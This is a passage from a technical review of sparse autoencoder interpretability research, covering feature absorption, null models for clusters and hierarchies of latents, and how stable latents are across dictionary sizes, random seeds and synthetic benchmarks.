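Correlation between concepts caused errors in the grouping methods but did not affect the blocks. But the featurizer often split a curved feature between two nearly perpendicular blocks, even when it had exactly one block per feature. A new selection rule, which stops overlapping blocks from being active together, raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. The featurizer also made the opposite error, putting up to three unrelated straight features in one block. A block therefore does not necessarily contain exactly one complete feature.

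For language models, Dalili and Mahdavi designed SASA, which selects groups of directions in a similar way and penalizes each group for using more dimensions than necessary. On the first-letter test for GPT-2, SASA's average absorption was 6.6%, compared with 37.2% for a standard SAE trained on twice as many tokens. The gap was smaller when they trained all the designs on the same data, with 4.6% absorption for SASA and 11.4% for the best ordinary SAE, a TopK design. Their labels for SASA's units were about as accurate as those for the best SAEs.

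One SASA group with six directions is active on days, months, years and seasons, whereas Engels and colleagues' three clusters for days, months and years contain 35 latents in total. Dalili and Mahdavi count this as an improvement, but the group may combine several features. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, parts that are never active together can count as separate features, and a word is seldom both a day and a year.

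### Curves from one-dimensional features

If the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues is right, one-dimensional features whose strengths vary together should be enough to rebuild any curve in the activations, as their plots of dates and colours suggested.

A simple case shows how. Give twelve month features perpendicular directions, and let each be strongest in the middle of its month and fade to zero three months either side:

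$$a(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \max\big(0,\ \cos(\theta-\theta_i)\big)\, w_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the time of year as an angle and $\theta_i$ is the middle of month $i$. This is the standard additive model, with one direction per feature and no negative strengths. As the year passes, the activation follows a closed curve in twelve dimensions. Projected onto its first two principal components, the curve is a circle. These components account for about 84% of the variance, and the next two account for about 15%. Someone who plotted only the first two could easily conclude that the model stores the date in a plane.

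Both descriptions can fit the same activations, and Engels and colleagues' definition allows the second, since features whose strengths depend on one another can be irreducible as a group. They acknowledge that the definition is purely statistical. The number of dimensions gives some evidence for telling the two apart, because twelve perpendicular features should leave a measurable part of the variance outside the plane, whereas a flat circle would not. But the curve block in InceptionV1 also spreads its variance over several planes, with 59% in the first, 18% in the second and 12% in the third, and overlapping one-dimensional detectors could produce a similar pattern.

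One of Gupta and colleagues' experiments on the days of the week favours the one-dimensional account. They wrote prompts that expressed different degrees of doubt between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the doubt grew, the activation moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre of the circle along one day's spoke, rather than round the circle towards the other day. This would happen if each day had its own feature and doubt weakened it. Separate features would not explain why the days' directions follow the calendar, although the statistics of text might.

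## Would random directions or untrained models show the same structure?

Some of the clusters and hierarchies of latents that the five views try to explain might also appear among random vectors or in an untrained network. Researchers use null models, which are randomised comparisons, to find out how much structure to expect in those cases. The choice of null model matters a great deal because each one keeps some properties of the real data and destroys others.

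### Angles between random directions

The cosine similarity of two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Gemma-2-2b's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02. Random directions in this space are nearly perpendicular, so finding that two concepts are also nearly perpendicular means little on its own. Finding that they are close is more informative, because in a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, a typical direction's nearest neighbour would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

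This comparison is too easy to beat, however, because real activations don't fill the space evenly. If we draw random directions from a Gaussian whose variances along its principal components are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Suppose that 100 dimensions carry nearly all the variance in the activations, in equal amounts. If random directions are drawn with the same covariance, the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Among 16,384 such directions, the cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour is typically nearly 0.4, even though there are no clusters. A fair random baseline for closeness should therefore have the same covariance as the activations.

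### Hierarchies as perpendicular differences

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived a precise prediction about hierarchies. It concerns a model's last step, which scores each possible next token $y$ by the inner product of the final activation with that token's unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. One can stretch the space of unembedding vectors and compensate in the space of activations without changing any score. The model's predictions therefore do not determine the angles between tokens, and one has to choose how to measure them. Park and colleagues chose whitening:

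$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma\big)$$

This subtracts the average vector $\bar\gamma$ and rescales the space so that the tokens vary equally in every direction.

They represent a concept such as "animal" by a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. Adding it to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. They proved that such a vector, if it exists, has the same inner product with every animal word and an inner product of zero with every other word. This gives the vector a natural length as well as a direction, and leads to the main result:

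$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot \big(\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}\big) = 0$$

A child's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular part. Siblings share the parent's vector, so they should have similar directions. A set of categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile forms a polytope with one corner for each category.

The researchers tested this on 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. They estimated the vectors with a form of linear discriminant analysis. When they used 70% of a concept's words for the estimate, the remaining words had projections near 1, as predicted, and random words had projections near 0. The cosine between a parent and the child-minus-parent difference was near 0. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

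They also added the plant-to-animal direction to the model's final activation. This raised the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of a reptile word against a mammal word by only −0.06. In every context, the change equals the inner product of the added vector with the difference between the two words' vectors, so the intervention measures the same geometry again and is not independent evidence of how the model behaves.

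### The same patterns in nonsense categories

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a critique posted online, applied the original code to other word lists. Five groups of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", showed the same perpendicular relations and formed polytopes. In a second set, of emotions, joy was nearly perpendicular to sadness, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions. They later replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones and found the same patterns for real animal categories.

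Joy and sadness are the weakest of these examples, since both are emotions and their words occur in similar sentences. The objection to polytopes is decisive, because four points form a tetrahedron unless they all lie in one plane, and four unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost never do.

Whitening helps explain the perpendicular relations. Let $X$ be the matrix of centred unembedding vectors, with one row for each of $N$ tokens. After whitening, the inner products between tokens are

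$$G = N\, X (X^\top X)^{+} X^\top$$

where the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse. $G$ is $N$ times a projection matrix. If the space had as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening would make all the tokens almost exactly perpendicular, whatever the model had learned. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so this is impossible. But if the whitened vectors have equal lengths, their squared overlaps add up to the smallest possible total, the same bound that the triangle of three features meets. A typical cosine is then about 0.022, for trained and random vectors alike. Particular pairs of words can still be much closer than that.

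When word vectors are perpendicular, the main result holds for any nested lists of words, even if the words are unrelated. Suppose the parent is six words with perpendicular vectors of length 1, the child is any three of them, such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and each concept is represented by the average of its word vectors. The parent's squared length and its inner product with the child are both 1/6, so the difference between parent and child is perpendicular to the parent.

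The critique attributes the result to random vectors being nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, but the result also depends on the word lists being nested. If the parent and child vectors were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent vector and the difference (child minus parent) would be −0.71 instead of zero.

### How far later controls answer the critique

The latest version of Park and colleagues' paper includes three controls. In the first, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from zero, as expected from the calculation above. In the second, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens but kept the word lists. The cosine stayed near zero, which supports the critics. Park and colleagues derive this result from the nesting of the lists in an appendix.

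In the third control, the researchers broke the nesting by drawing 70% of each concept's words independently, so a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. With the real vectors the cosine stayed near zero, but with shuffled vectors it moved to about −0.2. We would expect roughly this value from unrelated words. If the word vectors are perpendicular and the child has a third of the parent's words, the same calculation with averages gives −0.19.

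This answers the objection about nonsense categories well, because shuffling the vectors turns every category into a random collection. But it mainly shows that animal words share a component in the unembedding space, so any large sample of them has about the same average. The projections of held-out words had already shown this. Given this shared component, some of the perpendicularity follows from arithmetic. If a parent's vector is the average of its words and its children divide those words among them, the children's differences from the parent must sum to zero when weighted by size.

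Shuffling also destroys the statistics of text, so these controls cannot show whether the hierarchy reflects anything more than those statistics. Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence model also gives cosines close to zero, even with the same 70% sampling. A hierarchy can therefore outperform random vectors and still contain nothing beyond pairwise word statistics.

The result may not extend to SAE latents either. In Gemma-2B it disappears without whitening, and Park and colleagues' method of estimating the whitening works only for the final layer. Most SAE studies use middle layers and ordinary cosine similarity.

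Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found that it fails for mathematical concepts, such as groups and metric spaces, whose definitions determine which concepts include others. Gangloff used Park and colleagues' estimator, but applied it to the model's activations for texts about each concept instead of to unembedding vectors.

### Autoencoders trained on untrained models

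To test whether a pattern depends on what the model has learned, one can train an SAE on a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four variants:

- The model as it was at the start of training.
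- A model whose weights, including the vectors for input tokens, they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.
- A model randomised in the same way except for the vectors for input and output tokens, which kept their trained values.
- A trained model that received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that even the same word had no consistent representation.

They sampled 100 latents per SAE, had a language model describe each one from examples, and measured how well the description predicted which tokens activate the latent. In many settings, the first three variants scored about as well as the trained model, while the fourth scored near chance. Apparently, a consistent vector for each token is enough to produce latents that a language model can describe.

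The latents still differed in the range of tokens they responded to. This range tended to be wider in later layers of trained models, while latents in the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The gap in scores was also larger for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. Another study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse, with most words appearing rarely.

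A random layer can preserve sparsity in its input. If the input is $Dz$ plus noise, where $z$ is a sparse list of feature strengths and $D$ contains the feature directions, then multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$ plus noise. This changes the directions, but the same few features remain active. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues did not determine which of these effects explains their results.

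They scored latents one at a time, so their results do not directly concern clusters, but the choice of variant should still matter. Random token vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are nearly perpendicular, while trained ones are already close, and random layers may keep them close. A cluster that appears only with trained token vectors would come from those vectors rather than from the layers above.

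Co-activation in an untrained model is harder to predict. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, still combines earlier tokens when its weights are random, so activations from the same passage might share a component without any learning. Some of the agreement between co-activation and direction that Li and colleagues found in Gemma could therefore appear without training.

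### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They kept these parts at or near their random starting values during training. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
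|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder, same covariance as activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random decoder, evenly spread | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately the single best latent identifies a labelled concept, such as a profession or a language. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

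In 30 comparisons with three training runs each, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20, though their advantage in probing was small. Korznikov and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the baselines match trained SAEs. Random directions drawn with the covariance of the activations explained considerably more variance than evenly spread ones, so even a random dictionary benefits from matching the shape of the activations.

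The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction could then be

$$d_i = 0.8\,r_i + 0.6\,u$$

where $r_i$ is its random start and $u$ is a perpendicular direction that training has found. Two latents that share $u$ have a cosine of about 0.36, even if their starting directions are perpendicular. This baseline can therefore contain clusters of its own, and it would be a poor null model for them.

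If an SAE's decoder is frozen at evenly spread random directions, those directions can cluster only by chance. Yet the best latents of such an SAE identified concepts almost as well as those of a fully trained one, so high scores for single latents are not evidence about how the latents are arranged. Probes trained on the five best latents for each concept were 3% to 8% less accurate for the best baselines than for fully trained SAEs, but we can't tell from this whether the five latents are close together or nested.

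Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' prediction that the most common features emerge first. The true features were independent and had no clusters or hierarchy, so any excess of close latents in such a dictionary would have to come from the SAE itself.

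### What each null model keeps

The right null model depends on the claim, so *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses different ones for different measures. To test whether a classifier can predict a label from the activations, it shuffles the labels, which leaves the activations and their covariance intact. To test geometric relations between experimental conditions, it reorders the dimensions separately within each condition, which destroys those relations.

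A null model that destroys too much structure is easy to beat. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) assigns each latent's activations to another latent, which preserves the number of active latents and their strengths but makes the decoder add the wrong directions. Reconstruction becomes much worse, but according to the paper, the same would happen with an uninterpretable dictionary.

The problem is less obvious in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which studies co-activation among latents in the vision model DINO. One of its baselines shuffles the entries of the co-activation matrix, keeping the distribution of values and leaving the diagonal in place. But two latents that fire independently on shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of inputs fire together on a share $p_i p_j$, so a frequent latent has larger values throughout its row, and shuffling scatters them across the matrix. Independent latents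 with unequal frequencies would therefore differ from the baseline, even though they have no semantic structure.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a real result above it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread random directions | Number of latents and dimensions | Closeness is not an accident of packing |
| Random directions with matched covariance | Also the overall shape of the activations | Clusters go beyond that shape |
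| Each latent's activations shuffled across tokens | Frequency and strengths of each latent | Co-activation is not due to chance |
| SAE on an untrained model | Text, architecture and SAE settings | The model's training matters |
| Vectors built from word co-occurrence | Pairwise word statistics | The model adds to those statistics |
| SAE on synthetic perpendicular features | Chosen frequencies, correlations and SAE settings | The SAE does not create all the structure |

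The first three comparisons cannot distinguish between the five views, because all five predict more structure than chance. An untrained model tests the sparsity view, which predicts some distortion from the SAE whatever the model has learned. It cannot distinguish the map view from the data view, because randomising the weights removes both the model's own organisation and any correlations it learned from text. Word co-occurrence is the better test for distinguishing those two.

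Synthetic perpendicular features are most relevant to testing the sparsity and mixture views. If an SAE forms equally tight clusters from them, clusters in a real dictionary do not show that the model's features are close together. Testing the multidimensional view requires synthetic features whose strengths also vary together, because a set of one-dimensional month features can form a circle when plotted.

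### A null model for a hierarchy of latents

A null model for testing a hierarchy must preserve the topic of each passage but break the implication from child to parent. Shuffling each latent's activations across the whole dataset destroys both. A null model that preserved every pairwise co-activation count would also preserve the hierarchy, because the probability that the parent is active given that the child is active depends only on those counts.

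Shuffling the positions at which each latent fires within a passage is a reasonable compromise. Suppose an animal latent fires on 0.5% of all tokens but on 20 tokens in each 256-token passage about pets, and a dog latent fires only in those passages. If the two fire at unrelated positions, the animal latent is active on about 8% of the tokens where the dog latent fires, which is 16 times its overall rate, even though they share only a topic. Shuffling within passages would also give about 8%, whereas a true parent would be active on nearly all of those tokens. The test would not work for SAEs trained on embeddings of whole texts, which have no positions to shuffle.

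To find where the implication comes from, one would have to go beyond this null and repeat the whole procedure, including SAE training and the search for parents, on an untrained model and on synthetic features with similar frequencies and topics but no hierarchy. The SAEs should have the same dictionary size and L0. If the search finds as many parent-child pairs in either case, the number of pairs in the real dictionary is not evidence that the model learned a hierarchy.

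The comparison should also match pairs for distance. Gangloff compared 520 pairs, each made up of a mathematical structure and one of its ancestors, with unrelated pairs the same distance apart in the graph of definitions. Texts about a structure scored no higher on its ancestor than on an unrelated structure equally far away. If the pairs had not been matched, the ancestors would probably have scored higher because they tend to be nearer. Word statistics also reproduced the effect of distance.

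A hierarchy can nevertheless pass such strict comparisons. Gangloff trained a linear probe on statements that a mathematical object does or does not belong to a structure, then tested it on structures absent from its training. The hard cases were objects that belong to the parent structure but not the child, such as a group that is not abelian. The probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a true statement above one of these near misses, was about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. The same kind of probe using word counts scored 0.20. The larger model therefore represents inclusion well, even though the averaged concept vectors don't show it.

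## Does the structure stay the same across dictionaries, and do they recover a known hierarchy?

If a cluster or hierarchy belongs to the model, it should not depend much on the particular SAE. Researchers have checked this by comparing SAEs that differ in size or random starting weights. They have also trained SAEs on synthetic activations, where they know the true features and can see whether the SAE finds them.

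### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger SAE may have latents for information that a smaller one misses, or it may only describe the same information more finely. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested this with two SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. They added each of the larger SAE's latents to the smaller SAE in turn, which they call stitching, and measured the change in reconstruction error.

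Suppose the smaller SAE leaves an error $r = a - \hat a$ on some input, and the inserted latent adds $z\,d$ to the reconstruction. The squared error then changes by

$$\|r - z\,d\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(r \cdot d)$$

The new latent reduces the error only if the remaining error's component along $d$ is greater than $z/2$. If the smaller SAE already represents the same information, the stitched SAE counts it twice and the error rises.

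Bussmann and Leask classed a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. They called the others reconstruction latents.

| Latents in the larger SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

Leask and colleagues describe the threshold as somewhat arbitrary, but a simple case shows why it works. Suppose the input is $z\,d$ and the smaller SAE's nearest direction has a cosine of $c$ with $d$. The best reconstruction from that direction alone leaves an error of $(1-c^2)z$ along $d$, which is more than $z/2$ when $c$ is below 0.71. Real dictionaries do not always follow this rule, and Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma.

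Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure". Its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", and the two have a cosine similarity of only 0.35. The small dictionary therefore leaves out some information that the large one captures, rather than just representing it more coarsely.

The reconstruction latents include familiar cases of splitting. In a discussion of the post, Bussmann and Leask reported that the smallest SAE has a single weekday latent, while one with 49,152 latents has a latent for each day and a few that fire on several days. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the seven day latents' directions. We would expect this from an SAE with only one latent for all seven days, whether the model stores the days as a circle or as seven separate features.

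Other reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE. Splitting does not explain this, because a latent produced by splitting should have one parent. Leask and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE combines features so that fewer latents need to be active. For example, it might replace "blue" and "square" with a single latent for blue squares.

### Autoencoders trained on decoder directions

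Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from a smaller dictionary of meta-latents. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active per direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for Android combined mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. To test the decompositions, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latents they described. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

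The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. If the directions were random and evenly spread in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain only about 5%. Training the meta-latents would raise that figure, but probably not close to 55%. The dictionary therefore has much shared structure, although some of it may reflect the overall shape of the activations.

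Meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such an SAE, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large SAEs are often compositions of those in small ones.

The result fits the mixture view well, but it is also consistent with the other views. If the model places its own features for Einstein and other scientists near each other, their directions will share a component that a meta-SAE will find. Absorption would also produce shared components. A meta-SAE shows that latents can be divided into interpretable parts, but it doesn't show whether the model also divides them.

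### How many latents two random seeds share

SAEs of different sizes differ in what they can represent, so a stricter test changes only the random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order.

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their latents first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama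 3 8B shared 30%.

Even across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run would find.

The share of matching latents depends on the SAE's size and type and on the matching rule. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports the highest figure, for an SAE with only 15 latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent had a near match in another run. The table combines these results with those of Peng and colleagues on text embeddings, all at a cosine threshold of 0.7.

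| Study | Latents | Directions compared | Average share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) | 15 | Not specified | 93% |
| Peng and colleagues | 512 | Decoder | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 | Decoder | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | 32,768 | Decoder | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
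| Paulo and Belrose | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |

The models in the table differ, so it does not isolate the effect of size, but Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger dictionaries when they held the model fixed. Overlap rose with longer training and fell as they allowed more active latents. Absorption lessens as more latents become active, so they infer that it is not the main cause of the differences between seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per input, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

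Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of other runs. About 81% of latents met this standard in an SAE with an L1 penalty, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with a similar L0. The L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%). *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) notes that published comparisons of L1 and TopK conflict, and that studies of stability differ in which sources of randomness they vary.

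### What a match means

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so one matched direction may account for only about half of the other's squared length. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the share of latents counted as stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found this for every type of SAE they tested, and the ranking of the types stayed the same.

The threshold is a particular problem within clusters. If two related latents in one dictionary have a cosine similarity of 0.8, both could match the same latent in another dictionary. One-to-one pairing prevents this, but it can still pair a latent with one that only resembles its true counterpart. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, one-to-one pairing and nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same results.

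A strict threshold can also reject latents that do correspond. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which studies a related method called sparse coding, describes a latent with counterparts in two other runs. The counterparts had decoder cosines of 0.65 and 0.79 with the original latent. All three responded to the same pattern in text, but a threshold of 0.7 would exclude the first counterpart.

Splitting creates a similar problem when we compare latents by their activations instead of their directions. Suppose one SAE has a single latent and another splits it into four, each matching the original's activations on a separate quarter of its inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the activation similarity between the original and a part is the square root of that part's share of the original's squared activation. If each part's share is a quarter, the similarity is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, so a threshold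 of 0.7 would reject all four parts even though together they reproduce the original's activations exactly.

Their alternative lets a latent correspond to several others. It weights each latent by its average squared activation, then allocates that weight among the latents of the other SAE using optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move mass from one distribution to another. Two SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the second latent's weight, an asymmetry that a yes-or-no match would not show.

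### Stable groups of unstable latents

A group of latents can be stable across dictionaries even if its individual latents are not. Suppose the model represents a concept as a circle. One SAE covers it with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other SAE, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7. Both groups still span the same plane and can reconstruct every point on the circle.

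Adding latents can change the result without making individual directions more meaningful. If each SAE has seven evenly spaced latents and one set is rotated by half a step, each latent's nearest counterparts are about 26 degrees away, with a cosine of 0.90. Every latent now has a match, even though the two SAEs divide the circle at different places.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in real dictionaries by comparing stable latents with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about fragments of words. Removing them affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even after the researchers adjusted for how often each group fired.

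Individual unstable latents differed from run to run, but as a group they spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The main directions along which the unstable latents varied in one SAE also explained most of the variation among those in the other SAEs, so the region they occupy recurs across seeds.

Their synthetic experiment shows how this could arise. They trained SAEs on sums of 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general positions and 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

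This is good evidence that instability is not just noise, but weak evidence that semantic clusters are stable. The real unstable latents spanned an effective 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. A region that large could hold many unrelated concepts, unlike the neighbourhood around the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Some of the difference in dimensions may arise because the unstable group is much smaller, and a smaller set of random directions spreads less evenly.

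*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent across seeds than individual latents. A direct test would cluster each SAE's latents separately, then check whether the clusters from different SAEs cover the same inputs and the same small subspaces. Random groups with the same size and latent frequency would provide a baseline. The test would have to compare whole clusters, because requiring individual latents to match would reject the circle in the example above.

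Stability also depends on the underlying model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds. The SAE and the architecture alone therefore do not explain the stable latents in the trained model, but a comparison with an untrained model cannot distinguish between the map view and the data view.

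A latent can be stable across dictionaries and still be incorrect. In the simplest case of absorption, the dictionary with the absorbed parent has a lower training loss whatever the random seed. Different runs could then agree on the same distorted hierarchy, so checking correctness also requires data whose true hierarchy is known.

### A synthetic dictionary with nested pairs

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested whether SAEs recover 256 known features in a 64-dimensional space. The features had random directions and formed 128 pairs. In a nested pair, the child could be active only when the parent was. Plascencia varied the fraction of pairs that were nested, the strength of the L1 penalty and the number of latents.

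Each ordinary feature was active on 1 input in 32, so an input without nesting had eight active features on average. Their strengths were random values between 1 and 2. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs with different seeds in each of ten settings, and defined three outcomes in advance:

- Recovery means that each of the 256 features has its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95.
- A merge is a single active latent that closely matches a weighted sum of two features. Both weights must be at least 0.1, the distance from the sum at most 0.05, and the cosine with each feature at most 0.9.
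- A split means that at least two active latents have a cosine of 0.95 or more with the same feature.

None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. Splits occurred in 5 of the 20 SAEs with 512 latents and in none of those with 256. Across all runs, only 215 of 51,200 possible feature matches (0.42%) met the threshold.

The SAEs nevertheless reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, with an error of at most about 0.1% of their average squared length. In a typical run, the median feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73. The best of 256 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.34, so the SAEs did better than chance but were far from recovering the features. The codes were also 10 to 28 times too dense. In the setting with the best median match, about 115 latents were active on an input with about six true features.

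Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. An extreme example shows how it can combine good reconstruction with poor recovery. Take the 64 coordinate axes $e_k$ and their opposites as 128 decoder directions. For any activation $a$,

$$a = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \mathrm{ReLU}(a_k)\,e_k + \sum_{k=1}^{64} \mathrm{ReLU}(-a_k)\,(-e_k)$$

This dictionary reconstructs every possible input exactly, with about 64 latents active, and its directions contain no information about the features. The trained SAEs did not learn exactly this dictionary, but because their codes were dense, they could also reconstruct inputs without learning the features' directions.

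Plascencia doubled the number of updates in the setting with the best median match, but the median cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small batches, as most researchers do, gave much the same result 64 times faster. This made it practical to cover the full grid of 165 settings with another 3,300 SAEs. None recovered the dictionary or merged a pair, although the 1,100 SAEs with only 128 latents could not have recovered all 256 features.

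### How far the result extends

The lack of merges need not contradict the theory of absorption, because the two concern different situations. The theory says that for two nested features and an ideal encoder, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and another for the parent and child together. Plascencia's SAEs had 256 features and a simple encoder. The result also does not mean that the latents were free of mixing, since a latent that mixed ten features would not count as a merge under the definition.

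The data were also difficult for this type of encoder. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8 in magnitude. With eight active features of strength 1 to 2, the interference on any feature's readout is typically about 0.5, which is large compared with the signal. A linear map and a ReLU may therefore be unable to find the sparse code even when the decoder directions are correct. Plascencia tested only a plain L1 design, with one draw of the feature directions and without the extra losses that many SAEs use to revive inactive latents.

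Nesting made little difference in the experiment, but this doesn't show that hierarchy is harmless. An unnested feature was active on 1 input in 32, while a nested child was active on 1 in 1,024. Increasing the nested fraction therefore made more features rare as well as dependent on a parent. A fair comparison would use unnested features that are active as often as the nested ones.

In the smaller toy trees used to test nested dictionaries, ordinary SAEs often learn recognisable features but absorb parent features into their children. In Plascencia's results, the failure comes earlier, because most features have no clear latent that could take part in a hierarchy.

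### Larger synthetic hierarchies

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test with conditions closer to those in a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active on each input. Of these, 10,880 features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and the deepest features are three steps below the root. A child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together.

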